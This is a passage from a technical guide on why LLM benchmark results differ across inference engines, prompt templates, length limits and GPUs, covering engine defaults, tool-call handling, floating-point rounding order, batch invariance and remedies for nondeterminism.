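The server decodes greedily with a small penalty and the script samples from the full vocabulary, even though both evaluators would truthfully report a temperature of 0.7.

Files with less extreme settings can have nearly the same effect. Another *generation config* on Hugging Face sets temperature 0.8, top-k 2 and top-p 0.6. vLLM applies top-k first, so top-p then removes the second token whenever the first has at least 60% of the pair's probability. In the five-city example, Canberra has 73% of the pair's probability at temperature 1. Sydney could appear only at temperatures above about 2.5, and vLLM now rejects values above 2.

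### How much engine choice changes scores

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how the choice of engine affected five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They ran each model in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with transformers as the reference. Every engine ran on the same type of GPU with greedy decoding and FP16 weights, and processed one request at a time. They applied the prompt template themselves so that no engine would use its own, and ran each configuration with twelve seeds.

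The table shows the gap, in points, between the highest and lowest scores among the engines, including the reference. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, SimpleQA tests factual recall, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
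| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The largest gap is on GSM8K, where the DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. All twelve Ollama runs gave the same score, so repeating the test alone would not have revealed a problem. The score was also low with sampling at temperature 0.7 instead of greedy decoding (61.7%), and on a different type of GPU.

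The difference in overall scores understates how many answers changed. Final answers from Ollama and transformers differed on 27% of the GSM8K questions, although the scores differed by less than 17 points. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's outputs averaged over 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in transformers.

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature at a time on three of the models. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in points.

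| Change | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Ollama's extra start token, Llama 3.1 8B | +8.3 | +4.6 |
| Remove Ollama's extra start token, DeepSeek 7B | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| Remove LMDeploy's extra start token, DeepSeek 7B | +4.7 | 0 |
| Turn off Ollama's repetition penalty, Llama 3.1 8B | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Turn off Ollama's repetition penalty, DeepSeek 7B | +11.7 | +1.5 |
| Turn off prefix caching, four engines and three models | −1.1 to +0.5 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
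| Turn off CUDA graphs, vLLM and SGLang | 0 to +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.5 |
| Change LMDeploy's tie-breaking, three models | −0.5 to +0.1 | −3.5 to 0 |

The first five rows cover defaults that an evaluator can correct. The Llama and DeepSeek templates already include a start-of-text token. Ollama added a second one even when Pape and colleagues used its raw-prompt option, and LMDeploy also added a second one for the DeepSeek model. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no start token.

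Ollama's default repetition penalty of 1.1 does the most damage in chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model has to repeat numbers from the problem. Suppose the correct digit has already appeared and has a logit of 20, while a wrong digit that has not appeared has a logit of 19. The penalty divides the correct digit's logit by 1.1, lowering it to 18.2, so greedy decoding picks the wrong digit. Turning the penalty off did not change Qwen3 4B's score on either benchmark, so the damage depends on the model.

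Numerical drift accounts for the last three rows. Prefix caching saves the KV cache for the start of a prompt and reuses it for later requests that start the same way, which splits the computation differently. CUDA graphs let the GPU replay a recorded series of operations instead of launching each one separately. Tie-breaking matters because two tokens can have exactly equal logits in FP16. PyTorch, the library under transformers, then takes the token with the lower ID, while LMDeploy's parallel routine picks one arbitrarily. All three features can change low-order digits or the choice between tied tokens, but none consistently raised or lowered scores.

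Most of the 16.6-point gap therefore comes from defaults. With Ollama excluded and LMDeploy's start token corrected, the DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores all fall between 78.2% and 78.5%. Pape and colleagues tested Ollama's two defaults separately. For the DeepSeek model, the gains from changing each one add up to more than the gap, so their effects must overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the 9.9-point gap between Ollama and transformers.

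On GPQA, however, the DeepSeek model's scores vary by 4.5 points, from 31.3% to 35.9%, even when Ollama is excluded. That is a difference of only nine of the 198 questions, and the largest effect of prefix caching is seven questions. Correcting defaults will not remove such differences, which are too small and irregular to show that one engine is better.

Differences between inference engines can still reorder models with similar scores. In transformers, Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model on GPQA by five questions, but in LMDeploy it trailed by one. Pape and colleagues found no other reversals in 20 comparisons with the transformers ranking, mainly because most of their models had widely separated scores. The sizes of all these effects are specific to the versions tested, such as Ollama 0.13.5 and vLLM 0.10.2.

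### Defaults hidden in the prompt template

A template can make the prompt depend on the date of the test. By default, the Llama 3.2 template puts the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared greedy outputs from three types of GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. One set of their runs continued past midnight, so it used two different prompts for the same question.

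The outputs then differed between GPUs and between seeds, as they would if the hardware had caused the difference. In runs that spanned two calendar days, Cooper and colleagues saw up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs whose outputs would otherwise have matched. The date affected outputs as much with their method for removing hardware differences as without it, so an evaluator could easily have concluded that the method did not work. Cooper and colleagues held the date constant in all their reported experiments. The templates of the other two models in their accuracy tests contain no date.

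Templates can also control whether a model reasons before answering. For Qwen3 and some DeepSeek models, the template accepts an `enable_thinking` argument, and vLLM's `--default-chat-template-kwargs` option sets its default for the whole server. A value in the request overrides the server's. If two servers have different defaults and the client sends no value, the same model reasons before answering on one server and answers directly on the other.

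An incorrect template usually causes no error. According to vLLM's documentation, choosing the wrong prompt format for a Cohere model silently creates a prompt unlike those in its training, and the model may then write text but no citations or tool calls. Similar problems can affect multimodal models. In the forum thread *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a user found that InternVL3 read text from images much less accurately in vLLM than in LMDeploy. A reply blamed an incorrect template in the model's files, since corrected. The thread includes no controlled test, so it is weaker evidence than the engine experiments, but the user had already matched the other settings and confirmed that the template had loaded.

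### Length limits and image resolution

Default length limits are often far too short for a benchmark. If a script doesn't set a limit, vLLM's sampling settings allow 16 new tokens and SGLang's native interface allows 128. The built-in limit in current versions of transformers is 20. Limits this low are easy to notice, but a limit of 2,000 tokens is more dangerous for a reasoning model because it cuts off only the hardest problems and leaves a plausible score.

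The context window, the maximum number of tokens in the prompt and answer together, also has to be large enough. Pape and colleagues allowed 32,768 output tokens for reasoning models and set the window to 34,816, leaving 2,048 for the prompt.

Engines sometimes accept a limit they cannot apply. A user's report, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, describes an attempt to cap a model's reasoning at 4,096 tokens. That version had no setting for this, so the user passed the cap through a field for extra arguments. vLLM accepted the request but ignored the cap, which appeared to work on a trivial test image. Current vLLM documentation lists the budget as a separate setting.

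For multimodal models, the image processor's resolution limit can matter as much as the length limit. Qwen2.5-VL uses roughly one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a scanned page of 2,240 by 3,360 pixels takes 9,600 tokens. If the max_pixels setting is about one million, the processor shrinks the page to at most 1,280 tokens, and letters 30 pixels high shrink to 11. The model may then fail to read small print that it could read at full size.

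Smaller images are faster to process, so server operators have a reason to lower this limit, and a reply in *Speeding up vllm inference for Qwen2.5-VL* recommends doing so. By default, a vLLM server rejects requests that try to change image processing, because larger images could overload it. The evaluator has to set the resolution when launching the server, or launch it with `--trust-request-mm-kwargs` to allow these requests.

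### Refused requests that look like wrong answers

In tests of AI agents, a model has to call tools, such as a function that reads a file. The evaluator usually sends the tool descriptions in a separate field of the request. The server inserts them into the prompt and later converts the model's text into a structured call. Both steps depend on the server's software and launch options.

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, ran nine small local models through Ollama on a task that required several tool calls. Ollama rejected every request for Phi-3 and two Gemma-3 models with an error that the model did not support tools. After its retries failed, the harness saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. A straightforward analysis of the saved conversations would give these models 0% for valid tool calls, although they never received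 the question.

When Tang and Zheng instead described the tools in the prompt text, Phi-3 made valid calls in 38% of its turns, averaged over eight task instances. The 95% interval runs from 12% to 75%, which is too wide to rank Phi-3 against other models but shows that 0% was wrong. Gemma-3-4B made a valid call every time it responded, but it failed to respond in about half of its recorded turns.

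The refusal also depended on the engine. llama.cpp ran the same request on the same Phi-3 and Gemma-3 weights. With its default launch options, vLLM refused the request for both models tested (Phi-3 and a small Qwen model). SGLang accepted it for the same two models but returned any call as ordinary text, which a harness may not recognize. vLLM needs `--enable-auto-tool-choice` and a `--tool-call-parser`, and SGLang needs the parser. Even with those options, neither model produced a structured call in vLLM.

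Putting the tools in the prompt text for every model does not solve the problem. Llama 3.2, which has built-in support for structured calls, made valid calls 60% of the time through the tools field, 44% through prompt text alone, and 82% when Tang and Zheng used both. They recommend using one interface for all models in a standardized comparison. For a test of a complete product, they accept model-specific options if the evaluator reports them.

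### An audit procedure

Evaluators can find most of these problems before running the full benchmark by comparing the settings the engine used with the ones they intended. The same comparison works for two engines, or for one engine before and after an update.

1. Write out every setting and send all of them with each request. The values that leave the model's distribution unchanged are temperature 1, top-p 1, top-k off, min-p 0, repetition penalty 1, and presence and frequency penalties 0. For greedy decoding, set the temperature to 0 and keep the penalties at these values. If the developer's recommended settings are in generation_config.json, copy them into the request so that every engine and calling method receives them.

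2. Log the token IDs of several complete prompts. In vLLM, `--enable-log-requests` does this when the logging level is DEBUG. Compare them with the IDs that the model's own tokenizer and template produce in transformers. Look for two start tokens, a date, unexpected standing instructions and the wrong thinking mode, and count the image tokens. If an engine does not log IDs, its count of prompt tokens can still reveal an extra one. SGLang also accepts token IDs as input, which bypasses the template and tokenizer entirely.

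3. Log the settings the engine resolved for each request and compare them with the list from step 1. vLLM prints them at the INFO level. Then send an open-ended prompt ten times at temperature 1.5. If all ten answers are identical, a filter such as Qwen2.5-VL's top-k = 1 is probably still active.

4. Compare the log probabilities of the first output token, before the answers have had a chance to diverge. vLLM can return them either before or after it applies penalties, temperature and filters. If the earlier values differ by more than a small rounding error, the cause is probably the prompt, the weights or the number format. If they agree but the later values differ, the cause is a sampling setting. As a guide to normal rounding, Pape and colleagues found typical errors below 0.01 between most engines and transformers.

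5. Run about 50 questions greedily in both configurations and compare the answers one by one, since equal totals can hide different mistakes. Count separately the answers that reached the length limit, the empty responses and the refused requests. None of these should enter the results as an ordinary wrong answer until the evaluator knows why it happened.

6. Save the logs and repeat the comparison after every software update. vLLM attaches a fingerprint to its responses that includes its version and a short code derived from its configuration, so a changed fingerprint shows that a new comparison is due. In the Qwen2.5-VL case, the evaluator had changed nothing except the vLLM version.

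## Why greedy decoding still gives different answers

Two evaluators who both use greedy decoding and match every other setting, including the template, filters and penalties, can still get different answers. So can one evaluator who runs the same test twice. Greedy decoding is a deterministic rule, but the logits it is applied to can change slightly from run to run. Many researchers assume that greedy decoding rules out such differences. For example, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, ran vision-language models once per condition with greedy decoding and reasoned that the decoder could not cause any difference between conditions.

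### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds after every addition. Adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each addition produces 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Rounded addition is therefore not associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$.

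GPUs round the result of each addition in binary, so the order of the additions can change the total. BF16 stores 7 fraction bits, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. Just above 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, both steps round back to 1. FP32 returns the same total in either order here, but adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders changes the last bits even in FP32.

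Longer sums can produce more different results when the order of addition changes. A script in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produces 102 different totals, although the true total is zero. A single layer of an 8-billion-parameter model computes thousands of sums, each with 4,096 terms or more.

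### What sets the order on a GPU

A matrix library contains many kernels (programs that run on a GPU) for the same multiplication. With a large batch, there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, many cores would sit idle, so the library may use a kernel that splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces on different cores and combines the subtotals. When Cooper and colleagues split the same sums into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, they got five different results.

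Batch size affects a request's result even though the requests in a batch are mathematically independent. Cooper and colleagues used NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS, to compute one request's share of a multiplication at twelve batch sizes between 1 and 64. On every GPU and for every layer shape they tried, the result at eleven of the twelve sizes differed from the result at batch size 1.

The GPU model affects results for two reasons. First, chips have different numbers of cores, so a common rule that adapts the split to the chip divides the same sum into 2 pieces on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100. Second, the chips' tensor cores (units for matrix arithmetic) round intermediate results in ways that differ between generations and that NVIDIA does not document. In nine test multiplications on tensor cores, the A100 and L40S results were always bit-for-bit identical, and the H100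 results always differed from both.

The number of GPUs also affects the order in which terms are added. If a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU computes part of a sum and the subtotals are then added together, so two GPUs group the terms differently from four.

The state of the KV cache can have the same effect. In an example from Thinking Machines, an attention kernel processes earlier tokens in blocks of 32, so 128 tokens take four blocks. If 80 are already in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it uses three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48. The total is then five blocks, which changes the order of addition.

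### Server load, not a race between threads

A common explanation is concurrency. Thousands of threads run at once, and if the GPU adds their results as they arrive, the order of addition depends on which threads finish first. The atomic add operation on GPUs works this way. Cooper and colleagues tested kernels that used it, and in 15 of 18 cases, all 50 runs gave different results.

Thinking Machines argues that this explanation is wrong for language models because the computation from tokens to logits normally contains no atomic adds. Multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bitwise identical results every time. A server also returns the same outputs when it receives exactly the same requests, batched in the same way.

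On a shared server, however, other people's requests change the batch size, which changes the order of addition. In the essay's terms, the kernels are deterministic but not batch-invariant. CPUs and Google's TPUs have the same problem.

To test this, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model returned 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, but it is good evidence for the batch explanation because replacing the kernels removed all the variation.

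Yuan and colleagues still give the older explanation, that thread scheduling determines the order of addition. However, their experiments vary the batch size and the hardware, which would change the order even without a race between threads.

An evaluator who runs a benchmark twice on an otherwise idle machine, with the same questions in the same batches, may get identical answers and conclude that the setup is reproducible. The answers can still change if the evaluator later uses a different batch size or GPU, or if other users start sending requests.

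### From a shifted logit to a different answer

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across repeated runs in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. They ran each test question 50 times, alongside other questions in batches of 2 to 16. The logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

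Under softmax, the same small change in logits moves a probability near 50% more than one near 99%. With two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the leading token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.06, a probability of 50% moves by about 1.5 percentage points, and a probability of 99% moves by about 0.06 points.

The noise was about the same size across all four models, all four chips, and versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that some models' outputs vary more because those models more often give their top tokens nearly equal probabilities or write longer answers.

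Greedy decoding picks a different token only when the numerical shift favors a competing token by more than the leading token's margin over it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The difference between their logits went from 0.125 in favor of "know" to almost zero in favor of "have". BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding one logit of that size to the neighboring value is enough to cause such a change.

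After the flip, the two answers may make the same points in different words, or the model may take a different approach and reach another result.

The two studies disagree about how batch size affects variation. Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU types and counts at each batch size and found that probabilities varied less at batch size 32 than at 8. Fu and colleagues repeated runs on one GPU and found that variation grew from batch size 2 to 16. The studies measured different kinds of variation, and neither identifies a safe batch size.

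### How often answers diverge

Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance of divergence by comparing the size of the margins with that of the shifts, both in nats, the natural unit for logits. A margin of 0.1 nats means the top token is about 1.1 times as probable as the second.

Across 2.6 million positions in the outputs of three models, the median margin $g$ was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, which is far too wide for rounding to change the chosen token. However, about 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie, and about 1 in 10,000 were within 0.001 nats. For small $x$, the share of positions with a margin below $x$ is roughly $\rho x$, where the density $\rho$ is between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat.

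If $\Delta$ is the change in the margin from one GPU to another, the probability $p$ that a given token flips, and the probability that an answer of $L$ tokens diverges, are

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_\Delta\!\left[P(g < |\Delta|)\right], \qquad P(\text{divergence}) = 1 - (1-p)^L$$

The factor of one half is there because a shift is as likely to widen the margin as to narrow it.

In BF16, the median shift between GPUs was 0.063 nats. With a density of 0.1 per nat, $p$ is ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.00315, or about one token in 317. With FP32 arithmetic, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018 nats, so $p$ is 0.0000009.

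| Answer length | Chance of divergence, BF16 | Chance of divergence, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 3.1% | 0.0009% |
| 100 tokens | 27% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 tokens | almost 100% | 0.9% |

The number of near-ties is proportional to the width of the window, so making the shifts ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer. No level of precision eliminates flips unless the two computations match exactly.

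The next table shows the divergence that Cooper and colleagues measured with BF16 and greedy decoding. In the rows for different GPUs, a problem counts as divergent if any two of the A100, L40S and H100 produced different text. The rows for the same GPU compare pairs of runs with different seeds. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the differences in these rows come from how the requests were batched.

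| Model | Comparison | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME'24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different GPUs | 66.6% | 79.6% | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Same GPU | 17.3% | 13.6% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Different GPUs | 70.8% | 83.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Same GPU | 6.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | Different GPUs | 88.9% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
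| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | Same GPU | 19.1% | 25.4% | 0% | 12.7% |

Between GPUs, 31% to 100% of problems diverged, so the worked figure of 96% for 1,000 tokens is realistic. These rates are somewhat higher than a comparison of two GPUs would give, because each problem has three chances to be counted as divergent. On average, the texts first differed after 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. With FP32 arithmetic, the share of problems that diverged was below 1% in every case.

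Cooper and colleagues also ran the calculation with the full range of measured shifts. The predicted divergence rate was typically 1.5 times the measured rate, across cases where the measured rate ranged from 0.08% to 100%. That is close for a model that treats the margin and the shift as independent.

Fu and colleagues suggest in general terms that an evaluator can use the same reasoning to estimate the risk from a single run. Most engines can return the log probabilities of the top two tokens at each position, and the difference between them is the margin. An answer with several margins below 0.1 nats is likely to change on other hardware.

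### How far scores move

Outputs with different text can still get the same score. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so a grader should accept a continuation that names either one. Evaluators therefore have to measure differences in scores separately from differences in text.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). All runs used vLLM and greedy decoding. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a math competition, and MATH500 has 500 math problems.

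| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The largest value, 9.15 points, is close to the 9.1 points of variation expected if a coin toss decided each of the 30 problems. It comes from only 12 configurations, so it is uncertain by about a fifth. FP32 removed the variation on AIME'24 and nearly all of it on MATH500. FP16 usually reduced it, but the DeepSeek Llama model varied more in FP16 than in BF16 on AIME'24.

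Answer length also varied. On AIME'24 in BF16, the number of tokens a reasoning model wrote for the same problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000, compared with about 120 to 210 for the two ordinary models. Part of that difference comes from the token limits, which were 32,768 for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. Some of the long answers may also be loops that ran to the limit. Even so, a single run is a poor guide to how many tokens a reasoning model needs, and therefore to its cost or response time.

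Two other studies found much smaller effects on accuracy. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran the same requests through a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The token sequences differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy differed by no more than 1 percentage point in any configuration. Of the 54 confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy, 2 excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about 3. Switching GPUs changed none of the nine conclusions they checked.

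The study used a small model, two GPUs with the same architecture, and vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which kept batching from adding to the differences. It shows that most token sequences can change without a visible effect on accuracy, but it does not rule out larger effects in other setups.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents. At temperature 0, the accuracy of seven models differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points between NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X. For the six models with a published comparison, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 on one type of hardware changed accuracy 1.3 to 9.4 times as much as switching hardware did.

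That comparison somewhat favors the conclusion that temperature matters more, because the temperature figure is the range of four scores and the hardware figure is the gap between two. If the scores varied only by chance, the range of four would be about 1.8 times the gap between two on average, so the model with a ratio of 1.3 shows no clear temperature effect. The other five models have ratios of 3.3 or more, which are harder to explain by chance.

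DeepSeek V3.1 did not fit the pattern. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, it scored 2 to 3 points higher on the H200 than on the MI300X. At temperature 0, it invented answers to unanswerable questions 6% of the time on the H200, compared with 14% on the MI300X. Roig suspects a difference in vLLM versions, since the software on the two machines was about two months apart. If so, the gap comes from a configuration difference, not numerical noise. A gap of several points between two types of hardware on a large test is a reason to check the software first.

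Unlike a configuration shift, numerical noise is about as likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one as the reverse, so its effects on accuracy mostly cancel over a large benchmark. They do not cancel in a study that counts how many answers changed. Javadov and colleagues measured how often a model's answer changed when they restored a missing image or text. The median rate was 70% on one task and 7% on another. Numerical noise is unlikely to explain much of the 70%, but it could account for part of the 7%. Running the unchanged prompt twice would show how often noise alone changes the answer.

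### Why small benchmarks and reasoning models fare worse

The changes cancel more completely when a test has more questions. Suppose a share $f$ of the questions switches between right and wrong when the GPU changes, with each direction equally likely. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f/N}$, where $N$ is the number of questions. If 10% of the questions switch, the standard deviation is 5.8 points on a 30-question test, 1.4 points on 500 questions and 0.3 points on 10,000.

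The DeepSeek Qwen model's standard deviation on MATH500 was 1.04 points. On a random set of 30 such questions, it would be about 4.2. The measured value on AIME'24 was more than twice that, so the number of questions alone does not explain the difference. By the same formula, about 11% of the MATH500 answers switched between right and wrong from one configuration to another, compared with about half of the AIME'24 answers.

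Long answers are one reason outputs differ under greedy decoding. A chain of thought with thousands of tokens is almost certain to diverge, usually early, with most of the reasoning still to come. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens are often very close in probability in reasoning models. In MATH500 runs with BF16, 99.6% or more of the reasoning models' answers diverged across the 12 configurations, compared with 90% for Qwen2.5 and 78% for Llama 3.1.

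The variation also depends on how many questions the model could get either right or wrong. Qwen2.5's score varied by only 1.7 points on AIME'24, about half of one question, probably because it fails most of those problems regardless of rounding. On programming problems, the DeepSeek Qwen model's standard deviation was 1.7 points for easy problems, 2.3 for medium ones and 1.2 for hard ones. These figures do not support a simple trend, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that variation grows with difficulty. A benchmark is most susceptible to this variation when the model gets many of its questions right about half the time, and evaluators often choose such benchmarks because they separate models well.

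Numerical noise also affects sampled decoding. Yuan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment at temperature 0.7 under six BF16 configurations. The standard deviation of the DeepSeek Qwen model's average AIME'24 score between configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs per average and 0.4 points with 64.

They treat this as extra variance caused by low precision and advise more runs with BF16. The evidence for that is weak. If the model solved every problem half the time, random sampling alone would produce standard deviations of up to 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 points with 64. With 64 runs, FP32 also had a larger standard deviation than BF16, at 0.7 points. Once two sampled answers diverge, the rest of each is another random draw, so numerical noise mostly replaces one draw with another. Averaging over runs reduces both sampling noise and numerical noise, whereas the result of a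 single greedy run still depends on rounding and the choice of hardware.

### Generated images

The same problem affects image-generation models. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six text-to-image models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They generated each image alone and again as part of a batch, with the same prompt and seed. Repeating a run exactly always produced identical pixels, so the differences between the two versions came from batching.

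Four of the models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually refines the whole image. Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro are autoregressive and generate an image token by token, as a language model generates text. The table gives the structural similarity between the image made alone and the one made in a batch from the same prompt, averaged over 100 prompts. A value of 1 means the two are identical. INT8 and FP8 are 8-bit formats that save memory.

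| Model | Type | BF16 | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | Diffusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.686 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | Diffusion | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.893 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.876 | – | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Diffusion | 0.875 | – | 0.863 |
| Emu3.5 | Autoregressive | 0.598 | 0.597 | – |
| Janus-Pro-7B, greedy | Autoregressive | 0.418 | – | – |

Batching changed nothing only for HiDream-O1 in BF16 and INT8. In every other case, no image exactly matched its single-image version, although FLUX 3 Klein's differences in BF16 and INT8 were too small to notice. Of the low-precision formats, only FP8 made HiDream-O1 and FLUX much less stable. INT8 also uses 8 bits, so the number of bits alone does not predict the effect.

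The autoregressive models were the least stable, as expected if flipped tokens cause the differences. Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of 576 tokens, and a change in an early token affects every later one. Greedy decoding barely helped. Janus-Pro's similarity was 0.418 under greedy decoding and 0.400 under sampling.

Changing the GPU affected Janus-Pro about as much as batching did, and none of its 100 images matched between an RTX A6000 and an RTX 6000 Ada. For Qwen-Image, changing the GPU had less effect than batching. Once images were batched, the batch size made little difference. Qwen-Image's similarity in BF16 fell from 0.875 with a batch of 8 to 0.853 with a batch of 32.

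In a separate test with Janus-Pro, Conde and colleagues kept the batch size at 8 and the padded prompt length constant, but changed the other prompts and the position of the tested prompt. The output stayed identical. This fits the explanation that the shape of the computation determines the order of addition, and that the content of other requests has no effect of its own.

Most of the batched images differed from those generated alone but were equally acceptable. A few were worse, including a scoreboard from Qwen-Image that had correct digits when generated alone and corrupted ones in a batch. The prompts included many fine stripes, grids and brick patterns, chosen because small numerical changes are most visible in them, so the averages probably overstate the effect on ordinary pictures. Evaluators comparing two image models should still generate both sets with the same batch size and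 GPU type, and should score images of text and digits separately, because a wrong digit is an error and not an acceptable variation.

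## Making inference repeatable, and what it costs

Answers from greedy decoding change from run to run because the order in which numbers are added changes. Software can keep that order constant, or it can use enough precision that a different order almost never changes a token. Each remedy in the table protects against only some changes.

| Remedy | The answer stays the same despite | These can still change it |
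|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed and framework flags | A repeat of the same requests in the same batches | Batch size, GPU type or count, engine version |
| Fixed batch shape | Different requests in the rest of the batch | Another batch shape, GPU type or count, engine version |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Any batch size and any other requests | GPU type or count, engine version |
| Fast decoding checked by a replay (LLM-42) | The same changes, for the requests that ask for it | GPU type or count, engine version |
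| FP32 computation (LayerCast) | Usually, any batch size, GPU type or GPU count | Very close ties between tokens |
| Fixed-order kernels (ReproFuse) | Batch sizes up to 64 and three generations of NVIDIA GPU | Operations outside the linear layers, such as attention |

### Seeds, flags and fixed batches

A seed fixes only the random draws, so it has no effect on greedy decoding, which makes none. In sampled decoding, PyTorch's usual sampling function can return different tokens when the batch changes, even with a fixed seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a replacement that computes a random number for each token from the seed, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, whatever else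 is in the batch. The output can still change if the logits themselves shift.

PyTorch also has a switch, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, that avoids operations whose results vary between identical calls. Yuan and colleagues warn that outputs can differ even with the switch on. The switch does not address the main cause, a change in batch size.

Fixing the batch shape addresses this nondeterminism. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, point out that most GPU kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape. At a fixed batch size, a request's result then depends neither on its position in the batch nor on the other requests. Ring all-reduce, a common way to add up subtotals from several GPUs, is an exception because it uses different orders for different positions in the batch.

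A batch shrinks as answers finish, so setting a maximum batch size of 32 does not fix its shape. *CoRun* (2026) solves this by padding, so that each stage of inference has a repeatable shape. *BlockLock* (2026) measured 5.4% to 6.9% extra latency for a similar scheme on two Qwen3 models, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled latency. That test used batches of four, so the slowdown at larger sizes is uncertain. An evaluator can also turn off prefix caching and send one request at a time, which needs no new software but leaves most of the GPU idle.

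### How batch-invariant kernels work

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Three operations in a language model involve long sums and need such a kernel: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

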